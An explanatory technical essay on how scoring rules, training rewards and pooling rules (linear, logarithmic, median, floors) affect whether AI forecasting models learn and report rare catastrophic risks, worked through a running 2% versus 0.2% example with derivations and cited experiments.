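# How aggregation rules change whether AI forecasters model rare catastrophic outcomes

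## Rare outcomes, scored forecasts and the places where a consensus can enter training

Forecast aggregation means combining several probability forecasts of the same event into one. The simplest rule is to average them, and the average is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts because errors in opposite directions cancel. Organisations that forecast with artificial intelligence now put the same question to several AI models and combine the answers. They could also use the combined answer in training, for instance by rewarding each model for staying close to it.

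Pulling forecasts toward a consensus may be a bad idea for rare outcomes. A tail outcome here means an event with a small probability, usually a catastrophe with a chance of a few per cent or less. If one model finds evidence that a disaster is ten times more likely than its peers think, averaging their forecasts hides most of the difference. A model that isn't rewarded for such discoveries may stop making them during training, depending on where in training the consensus is introduced. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on forecasts pulled toward a consensus and then measured its probabilities for rare events, so the argument rests mostly on derivations, with some support from experiments on people and from related areas of machine learning.

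### Training an AI forecaster

An AI forecaster is a system in which a large language model helps produce predictions that can later be scored against events. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the same criterion in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* and exclude commentary that nobody could score. The forecasts discussed below are probabilities for yes-or-no questions.

Developers train such a system by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-rewarded outputs more likely. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, which the forecasting start-up Mantic wrote in March 2026, describes one such run. Mantic collected about 10,000 questions asking whether some event would occur before some date. The events came after the end of the model's training data, so the developers knew the answers but the answers were not in that data.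 Research agents gathered background on each question. The model then made eight attempts at the question, each time reasoning in text and giving a probability. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compared the attempts and shifted the model toward those that had put more probability on what happened. On a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, made the research part of training. Their model chooses what to search for and read before it gives a probability, so the reward can shape those choices as well.

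AI forecasters of this general kind are now roughly as good as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce.

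### Scores that reward honesty

The model's belief, p, is the probability its evidence supports, and its report, q, is the probability it states. The two can differ. A scoring rule grades the report once the outcome is known. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a rule as *proper* if a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by reporting its belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

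The rule most used in training is the Brier score. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (q − y)², and lower is better. A forecaster with belief p expects to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no report can change. The other term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best only by honestly reporting p.

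The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is log q if the event occurs and log(1 − q) if it does not. Higher scores are better. Its expected value, p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), also peaks only at q = p. The log score penalizes extremely confident misses more heavily than the Brier score does. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) notes that quadratic rules such as the Brier score are bounded, while the log score falls to minus infinity if an event given zero probability occurs. Mantic found training steadier with the Brier score and suspected this was because the score is bounded.

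Two implementation details can break these guarantees at small probabilities. One is a floor under the log score, which keeps the penalty finite. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that with a floor of 0.1%, the score is no longer proper for events rarer than that, so a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance gets a better expected score by reporting zero.

The other fault is a step in standard GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Ye and colleagues show that this shifts the probability that training favours, because it divides the weight of each outcome by the spread of the scores when that outcome occurs. With a Brier reward and attempts clustered around 2%, the scores spread about 49 times more widely if the event happens than if it does not, so by their formula a true 2% becomes a target of about 0.04%. This figure is rough,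 because the formula describes a single update in the limit of large groups and the calculation ignores a small constant in the divisor. But the division pushes forecasts of rare events too low, even without a consensus. In their experiments, dropping it improved the probability scores and left accuracy about the same. Mantic dropped it too. The arguments that follow assume a training process with neither fault.

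### A catastrophe at 2%

Suppose an overseer asks several models how likely some catastrophe is within the next year. One model's evidence supports 2%, so p = 2%. The consensus, c, is the probability that its peers give, and here c = 0.2%. The overseer combines the two with a linear pool, a weighted average of probabilities:

a = wq + (1 − w)c.

Here a is the pooled forecast and w is the weight on the model's own report. Take w = 1/4. If the model reports honestly, a = 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 0.2% = 0.65%. Moving a forecast part of the way to the consensus like this is called shrinkage. (Other pools average odds or their logarithms, and can treat a lone warning quite differently.)

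The example concerns a warning that deserves to be heard. It assumes that the model's 2% forecast already accounts for its peers' forecasts of 0.2%. Without that assumption, shrinking the forecast toward theirs might be sensible, since their forecasts may reflect information the model lacks. Real overseers cannot tell from one number whether it already accounts for the peers' forecasts, and many lone warnings are mistaken.

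The outcome will not settle much either. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 98% on one view and 99.8% on the other, so it barely helps to decide between them. A year with a catastrophe would be stronger evidence, though still open to dispute. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) counts among forecasters' failures a summer forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, within the year. AI did solve one in that time. That alone cannot show that 5% was too low, since events with a 5% chance do happen. Alexander's case rests on a run of underestimates about AI progress.

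### Five places for the consensus

Whether the overseer's weighted average harms training depends on what the reward is computed from. There are five arrangements to distinguish, and in each one training lowers a loss, written here with the Brier score.

- **Only at use.** Training lowers (q − y)², which contains no consensus. The overseer computes the pooled forecast afterwards, for whoever has to decide.
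- **In the scored forecast.** Training lowers (a − y)². The model supplies q, the overseer mixes in c, and the outcome grades the mixture.
- **In a penalty.** Training lowers (q − y)² + λ(q − c)². The model answers to the outcome but also pays for its distance from the consensus, at a rate λ that the developers set.
- **As the target.** Training lowers (q − c)². The outcome has dropped out altogether, and matching the peers is all that counts.
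- **In a joint score.** Developers train a whole ensemble together on the score of its combined forecast. This resembles grading the mixture, except that the consensus is no longer fixed: training changes every member at once.

Using the consensus as the training target has a practical advantage. Xu and colleagues describe reward schemes that replace the eventual outcome with the current price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. An outcome arrives once, perhaps months later, and gives little indication of which step in the model's research helped, whereas prices arrive continually. But the model also learns the market's mistakes, including those caused by thin trading and by traders copying one another. Market prices at least draw on information about the world, while a reward for agreeing with other models may not.

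### Pooling only at use

Published forecasting systems commonly combine forecasts when the system is used. Mantic trained its model on the model's own forecasts and only then looked for the best combination with other models, which was two samples from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The system that led the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard in July also uses an ensemble, and another language model reads the members' reasoning and issues the final forecast. *TimeSeek* (2026) treats fixed averages of model and market forecasts as a starting point and proposes rules that vary with the circumstances. Larger pools can do worse than smaller ones. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, far behind the team of ten.

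This kind of pooling doesn't change the model's incentive. The expected training loss is (q − p)² plus a constant, and it doesn't depend on w or c, so the best report is 2% whether the overseer later gives it a weight of one quarter or discards it. The incentive to do research is also unchanged, because evidence that moves the model from 0.2% to 2% improves its training score by the same amount however the overseer uses the report.

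Pooling may still keep the warning from the person who needs it. If a ministry takes precautions when the risk of a catastrophe reaches 1%, the model's report of 2% would have triggered them, but the pooled forecast of 0.65% does not. The overseer can undo this loss because it occurs only when the reports are combined. Anyone who knows w and c can recover the model's report from the pooled forecast, since (0.65% − 0.75 × 0.2%) ÷ 0.25 = 2%. It is easier still to keep the individual reports and look at the highest. Neither method can recover the warning if the model never learned about the danger.

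All this holds only while pooled forecasts do not affect how developers train or select models. If developers train the next model to imitate pooled forecasts, the consensus becomes a training target. If they keep or discard models according to how well the pool does, they are selecting on the pooled score even though no single training run includes it. Such selection need not favour conformity. Mantic measured how much the best ensemble's performance fell when it removed each member, and the two hardest to replace were Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model, whose forecasts were accurate and also differed from the others'. However, the test averaged over ordinary tournament questions, and a model that differs usefully on those may not be especially useful for forecasting catastrophes.

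A consensus can also reach a model as information, with no change to the reward. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, shows forecasters a recent market price along with each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared runs of the benchmark's baseline models with and without that price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.93. Afifi and colleagues found that every model they tested converged on the crowd once it could look up the price, so they hid the price during training. The Brier score remains strictly proper when the price is visible, because a model still gets its best expected score by reporting its belief, which now takes the price into account. But the model gains less from doing its own research, because it can get most of its score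 by copying the price.

### Learning, holding and reporting

"Modelling the tail" can mean at least three things. A model may *learn* about a rare outcome by spending searches, computation or network capacity on it, *hold* the result internally in a form that could affect its answers, or *report* it. Two models might both report a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, one because it never investigated and has no better estimate, the other because training favoured that answer even though it investigated and holds an estimate of about 2%. An overseer might be able to elicit the 2% from the second model with a different reward or a differently worded question, but the first model has no such estimate to elicit.

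A reward computed from reports also cannot distinguish between these two models. It acts directly on q, and affects what a model learns or holds only to the extent that this changes the score of its reports. The reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages knowledge that never changes a score. The model may keep such knowledge because it needs it for other tasks, or lose it if the capacity is more useful elsewhere.

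Ye and colleagues come closest to measuring the parts separately. They split a forecaster's expected shortfall into two gaps. The information gap is the difference between what all the available evidence supports and what the gathered evidence supports. The reporting gap is the difference between what the gathered evidence supports and what the forecaster reports. To see which gap training had narrowed, they saved the articles their model retrieved before and after training and gave both sets to several models that could not search. All of these models forecast better from the articles retrieved after training, by 0.011 to 0.016 on the Brier score. Given identical articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060. Rewarding reports therefore improved the search too, but its effect on the reports was about four times as large. The experiment does not measure holding, because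 the reporting gap doesn't distinguish a model that misunderstood its evidence from one that understood it and stated something else.

The indirect route can also fail when the reward is sound. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained a model to answer open questions and attach a confidence to each answer. With the Brier score as the only reward, a correct guess made with low confidence earned very little, and the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding a reward for correct answers cut that to about 4% and improved the Brier score. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe is a different task, but the same problem would arise. Where knowing more barely changes the reward, a model can learn to stop working out the answer, and its forecasts may still look well calibrated.

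The consensus also often determines which questions a model trains on. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions that the market priced between 10% and 90%, to exclude those the crowd had already settled. Training then cut the model's search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question while its calibration improved, so searching less seems sensible on questions of that kind. But a question about a catastrophe that the market priced at 0.2% would have been excluded, so the reward could not have taught the model when to search further for a remote danger. Forecasters encounter such extreme prices in use, and Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

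## How much a proper score pays for knowing about a rare outcome

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, but that doesn't guarantee a large gain from making those beliefs more accurate. For a catastrophe with a 2% probability, the gain can be very small, even when training doesn't use a consensus forecast. This baseline matters because a consensus can weaken the incentive to model the catastrophe only if the scoring rule provides one.

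### The value of tail knowledge

In the running example, the model's evidence supports p = 2%, while its peers report c = 0.2%. Suppose the developers score the model's own report and ignore its peers' reports. Without its research, the model would also have reported 0.2%. The value of tail knowledge is the expected improvement in the model's score from reporting p instead of c, when p is right. The figures here are calculated from the definitions of the scores, not measured.

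Under the Brier score, this is just the squared distance between the two reports:

(p − c)² = (0.02 − 0.002)² = 0.000324.

Under the log score, with natural logarithms, it is

p log(p/c) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − c)) ≈ 0.028.

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of c from p, a standard measure of what a forecaster loses by using one probability when another is correct.

The two scores have different scales, so 0.000324 and 0.028 are not directly comparable. A more useful comparison is with how much each score rewards an ordinary piece of knowledge. Suppose the consensus on a question is 50% and the evidence supports 60%. Knowing this improves a forecaster's expected score by 0.01 under the Brier score and by about 0.020 under the log score. The Brier score therefore rewards the tenfold warning about a catastrophe only about 1/31 as much as this modest correction, while the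 log score rewards the warning about 1.4 times as much as the correction.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities and the log score on relative ones. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe the choice between them as a value judgement. Someone who picks the log score treats 1% and 0.1% as quite different forecasts, while someone who picks the quadratic (Brier) score treats them as nearly the same. An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against its belief, is a curve that bends upward. If a forecaster believes p but reports c, its expected score lies on the tangent to the curve at c, so knowing p raises the expected score by the gap between the curve and the tangent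 at p. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, but the log curve bends at a rate of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50%, about 51 at 2% and about 501 at 0.2%.

The difference also affects how the scores rank wrong forecasts. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) shows that when an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. That seems too strong, since the correct forecast still scores better than both. But a model in training is seldom exactly right, so the ranking of its errors matters. If the true risk of a catastrophe is 2%, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 4.1%, and a model already at 0.2% worsens its expected score by only 0.000076 if it drops to zero. Serafini and colleagues suggest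 that the log score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also favours the log score for rare events because it is sensitive to small probabilities.

The log score also helps with warnings because it rewards raising a forecast that is too low more than lowering one that is too high. If the peers say 2% and the evidence supports 0.2%, correcting them adds about 0.014 to the expected score, half as much as when they say 0.2% and the evidence supports 2%. The Brier score rewards both corrections equally.

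### Deciding whether to look

All of this assumes that the model has already found the evidence. Before a search, the result is uncertain, and most searches for a hidden catastrophe find nothing.

Suppose the model shares its peers' estimate of 0.2%, that this estimate is well calibrated, and that the highest risk a search could reveal is 2%. Its estimates after searching must average 0.2%, so it can reach 2% at most one time in ten. In that most favourable case, the other nine searches rule the event out completely, and searching improves the expected score by 0.000036 under the Brier score and 0.0046 under the log score. On an even-odds question, a search that is equally likely to end at 40% or 60% improves it by 0.01 and 0.020 respectively. The Brier score therefore rewards investigating the rare event nearly 280 times less. Even the log score, which gives a large reward for already knowing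 about a remote danger, rewards searching for one about four times less than searching on the even-odds question.

Research and network capacity are both limited, and this gives an effort condition. Let V be the expected gain on a question where the knowledge helps, f the share of training questions of that kind, and k the cost of the knowledge, averaged over all questions and measured in units of score. Learning pays only if

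f × V > k.

The gain may have to outweigh an explicit penalty for long reasoning, or the value of whatever else the model could have learned with the same capacity. A model that can recognise the relevant questions runs extra searches only on those, so it need only compare V with the penalty for searching there. But general knowledge, such as how a financial collapse spreads, takes up capacity whichever question comes next, so f matters a great deal. Suppose some capacity could store knowledge that improves the expected Brier score by 0.000324 on one question in a hundred. Using that capacity instead to move a forecast from 50% to a correct 60% on one question in about 3,100 would improve the average Brier score by the same amount. Under the log score, it would have to do so on about one question in 70.

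When capacity is scarce, training should push in the direction this condition describes, even though reinforcement learning doesn't calculate the condition. With spare capacity and no drawbacks to using it, any positive V would be enough in principle.

### Research on paying for information

A small theoretical literature addresses this problem. It starts from the point, made in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021), that any proper rule elicits an honest forecast once the forecaster has formed one, but some proper rules give little reason to first gather information that takes effort to obtain.

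*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) studies a forecaster who can make an effort to improve on a prior belief, and does so only if the expected gain in score outweighs the effort. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, because otherwise the designer could strengthen the incentive just by multiplying every score. The best rule for a yes-or-no event works like a bet at the prior odds. With a prior of 0.2%, a forecaster who thinks the event is more likely than that gains 1 if it happens and loses about 0.002 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who thinks it is less likely gets nothing either way. Under this rule, the favourable search described above raises the expected score by 0.0018, which is 50 times as much as under the Brier score. The overseer needs to know only the prior to set up the rule. If the prior is the peers' forecast, the rule works as a bet against the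 consensus.

Li and colleagues also show that the Brier score can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule for a particular problem. Where a tailored rule provides an incentive of 0.01, the Brier score may provide as little as 0.0001. But a designer who doesn't know the prior cannot do much better, because they prove that no single fixed rule can improve on the Brier score's worst case by more than a factor of 32. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable choice for a mixed set of questions, although its incentive on rare events can still be tiny.

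*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) allows for many levels of effort. An expert must predict a coin of unknown bias and can first pay to flip it as many times as they like. The expert stops when another flip would add less to the expected score than it costs. If p is the coin's probability of heads and flips are cheap, the number bought is roughly proportional to the square root of the product of p(1 − p) and the curvature of the score's curve at p. For the log score these two factors cancel, so the expert buys the same number of flips whatever the bias. Under the Brier score, by this formula, the expert buys about 28% as many flips for a coin that lands heads 2% of the time as for a fair coin, and about 9% as many for a 0.2% coin.

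The same effort still gives a forecaster a less precise estimate of a rare outcome, relative to its probability. After 1,000 flips, the typical error in the estimated chance of heads is about 3% of the true value for a fair coin, but about 22% for a coin that lands heads 2% of the time. So even under the log score, a forecaster's estimate of a rare event's probability will be rough relative to its size, unless evidence about the event is unusually easy to get.

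Neyman and colleagues also rank the rules with an index proportional to the expert's average error. The index is 0.260 for the log score, 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.253 for the best possible rule. These values are close, even though the rules treat the tail very differently, because the average covers coins of every bias in equal proportion and only one coin in 50 has a bias below 2%. An average over ordinary questions can hide a large difference in the tail in the same way.

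### Five proper scores compared

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper score matters when training a forecaster. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, five times, changing only the reward. They drew yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, using 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. About 28% of the events happened. The model read summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned, and then gave a probability.

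Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which is also proper and bounded, and two scores from the beta family: Beta(8,8), which emphasizes probabilities around 50%, and Beta(2,8), which emphasizes low probabilities. In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. Ranking is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not.

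| Training reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Ranking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
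| No training | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

All five rewards improved the model, and the log- and Brier-trained versions each came first on their own score. But the main comparison has only one training run per reward, so chance could explain the smaller differences. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each, the order on the Brier score reversed, with the log-trained models averaging 0.1651 and the Brier-trained ones 0.1662. The models also used different amounts of computation, because the condition with the longest answers produced about seven times as many tokens as the one with the shortest.

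One difference did persist across the seeds. A statistical model that separates forecasting errors into bias, noise and missing information indicated that Brier training had extracted more relevant information from the articles, while log training had left less bias and noise. The Brier score may therefore encourage more learning on these questions, but this result is little evidence about rare events. The calibration measure sorts forecasts into ten bins, so 2% and 0.2% fall into the same one. If tail knowledge worth 0.000324 applied to one test question in a hundred, it would change the average Brier score by about 0.000003, whereas the 95% confidence interval for the gain from Brier training is about 0.02 wide.

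Beta(2,8) is less suited to catastrophes than it sounds, because its weight peaks at probabilities around 12.5% and falls to nothing at zero. By its formula, it rewards the knowledge in the running example about half as much as a Brier score with the same total weight does. Developers who want to reward knowledge about rare outcomes would need a score weighted much closer to the extremes.

### Why the group average is not a consensus

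As in Mantic's training run, the model in this experiment made eight attempts at each question and the algorithm compared them, here by subtracting the group's mean score from each attempt's score. This averaging could be mistaken for shrinkage.

Once the outcome is known, the algorithm averages the eight attempts' scores, not their forecasts, and subtracts that mean from each score, so the differences between scores stay the same. Suppose seven attempts give a forecast of 0.2% and one gives 2%, and the true probability is 2%. With the Brier score as the reward, the 2% forecast scores 0.0312 above the group mean if the catastrophe happens and 0.00035 below it if not. Its expected advantage is 0.02 × 0.0312 − 0.98 × 0.00035, or about 0.00028. That is seven-eighths of the expected score difference between the two forecasts, which matches a proof by Ye and colleagues that subtracting the mean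 of a group of G attempts multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged.

Turtel and colleagues left out two other common steps because each would have altered the incentive. The first, dividing by the group's standard deviation, pushes forecasts of rare events too low. In the example, it would make the lone attempt's advantage +2.65 if the catastrophe happened and −2.65 if it did not, so the correct forecast would have an expected advantage of about −2.5. The second, a KL penalty, penalizes the model for moving away from the original model's outputs, which makes it trade accuracy against staying close to them.

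### What clipping removes

The log score strongly rewards tail knowledge because its penalty for a confident miss has no limit, but developers often have reasons to set one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a question and state their confidence, with one reward for being correct and another for the confidence. They show that with an unbounded log score, such a model can do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. Suppose its best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Stating this honestly earns, on average, 0.5 for correctness and −0.69 for confidence, a total of −0.19, whereas a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average, more than the wrong one. A model that forecasts a fixed event can't raise its score this way because it doesn't choose the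 event, but an infinite penalty can still disrupt its training.

Turtel and colleagues dealt with this by clipping all forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the worst possible log score to about −6.9. Unlike the floor that Ye and colleagues analysed, which favours a false report of zero, clipping gives every report from zero to 0.1% the same score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.01% therefore has no incentive to report that rather than zero.

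The running example lies above the clipping limit and keeps its full value of 0.028, but clipping reduces the value of forecasting rarer dangers correctly. Suppose the peers' forecast for a catastrophe is 0.01%, which clipping raises to 0.1%. If the true risk is 0.1%, a correct forecast is worth 0.0014 more than the peers' under the ordinary log score and nothing more after clipping. If the true risk is 0.2%, clipping cuts the difference from 0.0041 to 0.0004. A developer who cares about risks of one in several thousand would have to set the limit well below those risks and accept larger penalties when a confident forecast fails.

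### Too few catastrophes to learn from

Knowing about a rare outcome improves a model's expected score, but training uses the outcomes that actually occur. In the running example, 98 questions in 100 end without a catastrophe. On each of these, the model that reported 2% scores worse than its peers by 0.0004 on the Brier score or 0.018 on the log score. On each of the other two, it scores better by 0.036 or 2.3. Training therefore pushes the model slightly toward the consensus on most questions and strongly back when a catastrophe occurs.

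The log score can also be used to calculate how many resolved questions it takes to distinguish 2% from 0.2%. If 2% is right, each question adds an average of 0.028 to the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 requires a total of log 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 106 questions. The questions must be independent, so eight attempts at one question count once, and going over the same questions again adds no evidence.

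Telling 2% from 0.2% takes 106 questions, fewer than the roughly 149 needed to tell 60% from 50% to the same standard. A training set contains thousands of ordinary questions, but there may be very few on which the peers say 0.2%, the evidence supports 2% and the answer is known. If all the questions cover the same kind of catastrophe, one year each, 106 of them take more than a century. Pooling different kinds of catastrophe is quicker, but it only tests whether the model's 2% forecasts are right in general, and a model could pass that test while being badly wrong about any one danger.

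The figure of 106 is also only an average. Even when the true risk is 2%, there is about a 12% chance that none of the 106 events happens, and the record would then favour the mistaken 0.2% by about 7 to 1. More cautious tests need more data. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 cells, each covering a small region, period and range of magnitudes, and compared a forecast of a 0.1% earthquake probability per cell with a forecast one-third as high. Their test favours the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than two do. If the higher forecast is correct, the test will favour it only about one time in five. The thresholds are the same for the Brier and log scores because both comparisons depend only on the number of earthquakes. Changing the score can increase the reward for knowing about a rare event, but it cannot make the outcomes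 more informative.

If a catastrophe has never happened, every resolved question about it has the answer "no". Under a proper score, a forecaster that assigns the event a 2% probability still maximizes its expected score by reporting 2%, because that expectation includes the cases in which the event occurs. The training data contain none of those cases, so on these questions alone, a lower report always earns a better reward, down to zero or the clipping limit. A catastrophe severe enough to end AI development could never appear as a "yes" in a later training set, however likely it had been.

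A long run of uneventful years doesn't justify a forecast of zero. In Neyman and colleagues' model, an expert who sees no heads in 100 flips still reports about a 1% chance of heads, because they started with a belief about which coins were plausible. A language model would need to get a similar starting belief from its earlier training, or from questions about events that do occur, such as near misses, smaller disasters and failures of individual safeguards. Training can reward a model for knowing about those events. Whether the model applies that knowledge to the larger catastrophe depends on how it generalises, because it gets no reward for forecasting the catastrophe correctly.

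## What different pooling rules do to a lone warning

Suppose one model has found the evidence for a 2% risk and honestly reports it, while three peers report 0.2%. An overseer combines the four forecasts with equal weight, and nobody trains on the result. How much the combined forecast reflects the warning depends on the pooling rule. The figures for this example are calculated from the rules' formulas and are not experimental results.

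### One warning, five rules

The linear pool gives 0.65%, as before. The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the pooled forecast a satisfies

log(a/(1 − a)) = w log(q/(1 − q)) + (1 − w) log(c/(1 − c)).

The log-odds are −3.89 for 2% and −6.21 for 0.2%. Their weighted average is −5.63, or a probability of about 0.36%. Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it so that "yes" and "no" add up to 100%. A geometric mean lies closer to the smaller numbers than an ordinary average does, so the logarithmic pool pulls a lone high forecast down further.

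Suppose three models forecast a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe and a fourth forecasts 2%. A linear pool with equal weights averages the forecasts and gives 0.65%. The median is the middle forecast or, with an even number of forecasts, the average of the middle two. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. Both give 0.2%, the same as if the fourth model had agreed with the others. Some ensembles also set a minimum for the pooled forecast. A 5% minimum would raise either 0.65% or 0.2% to 5%.

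The table also covers a much stronger warning, and a case in which one of the peers rules the event out.

| Pooling rule | 2%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.2% | 50%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.2% | 2%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.65% | 12.65% | 0.60% |
| Logarithmic | 0.36% | 0.94% | 0% |
| Median | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Linear with a 5% floor | 5% | 12.65% | 5% |

To trigger precautions at the ministry that acts on a risk of 1%, a lone model's evidence would have to support a risk of 3.4% under the linear pool and 56% under the logarithmic pool. No lone report could trigger them under the median or the trimmed mean. Under the 5% floor, precautions would always be in place, even when all four models reported 0.2%, so the ministry could learn nothing about low risks from the forecast.

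A lone report can move the median if it crosses the middle of the group's forecasts, but not far. If four models report 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4% and a fifth changes its forecast from 0.2% to 2%, the median rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. It would rise by the same amount if the fifth model reported 90%.

In a logarithmic pool, any member with positive weight can make the pooled forecast zero by reporting zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. If another member reports 100%, the pool is undefined, because it would have to add minus infinity to plus infinity. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude infinite scores from their theory of pooling for this reason. A forecast close to zero has nearly the same effect as zero. If one of the three peers reports one in a million instead of 0.2%, the logarithmic pool falls from 0.36% to 0.05%, while the linear pool only falls from 0.65% to 0.60%. An overseer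 who uses a logarithmic pool therefore has to decide how low a member's forecast may go, and this decision can affect the result more than the warning does.

Adding more models that agree with the peers dilutes the warning under every rule. With one model at 2% and nine at 0.2%, the linear pool gives 0.38% and the logarithmic pool 0.25%.

### Matching the pool to the score

Neyman and Roughgarden show that each proper score for yes-or-no events has a matching pool, which they call the quasi-arithmetic pool. It is defined using the curve that plots an honest forecaster's expected score against its belief. The pool takes the weighted average of the curve's slopes at the members' forecasts and returns the probability at which the curve has that average slope. For the Brier score, the slope is linear in the probability, so averaging slopes is the same as averaging probabilities, which gives the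 linear pool. For the log score, the slope is the log-odds, so the pool averages log-odds, which gives the logarithmic pool.

Neyman and Roughgarden argue that choosing a scoring rule involves a value judgement, and that whoever makes it should pool forecasts by the same judgement. For forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, the linear pool gives 0.55%, while the logarithmic pool gives 0.32%, which is about three times the lower forecast and a third of the higher one.

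They also prove a guarantee they call max-min optimality. The matching pool scores better than a member picked at random would on average, if the probabilities of picking each member equal the weights. The margin is the same whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as large a margin. In the running example, the linear pool's margin on the Brier score is 0.00006 and the logarithmic pool's margin on the log score is 0.0030, in years with or without a catastrophe.

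This guarantee gives some protection against trusting the wrong member, but it doesn't show that the pool is close to the truth. If the warning is right and the risk is 2%, the logarithmic pool's expected log score is 0.018 worse than the lone report's, while the linear pool's is only 0.009 worse. The logarithmic pool weakens the warning more, even though it is the pool that matches the log score, which gives more credit for knowing about small probabilities.

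This happens because the matching pool is defined by a different criterion from the one an overseer is likely to have. Neyman and Roughgarden describe it as the probability that, if correct, would make the members' forecasts least wrong on average. An overseer may prefer the forecast that would be least wrong if one of the members turned out to be correct. Krüger (2026) notes in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that, for the log score, the linear pool meets this second criterion. The Brier score belongs to a family called kernel scores, for which the penalty for mistaking one forecast for another is the same in either direction, so the linear pool meets both criteria.

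An overseer can therefore read the linear pool's weight on a warning as a degree of trust in it. An overseer who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the risk is 2%, and otherwise believes it is 0.2%, should forecast 0.65% under any proper score. If the overseer thinks the warning has less than about a 16% chance of being right, the logarithmic pool of these four forecasts has a better expected log score than the linear pool. The overseer has to estimate that chance separately, because it can't be calculated from either formula.

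### When shrinking is right

Averaging forecasts has strong statistical support. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) give the standard identity that the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus their average squared distance from the average. So whenever the members disagree, the average forecast has a lower squared error than its members have on average. In the running example, the average squared distance is 0.00006, the guaranteed margin from earlier. If the members' errors are independent and centred on zero, they also tend to cancel, and averaging n equally noisy forecasts divides the variance of the error by n.

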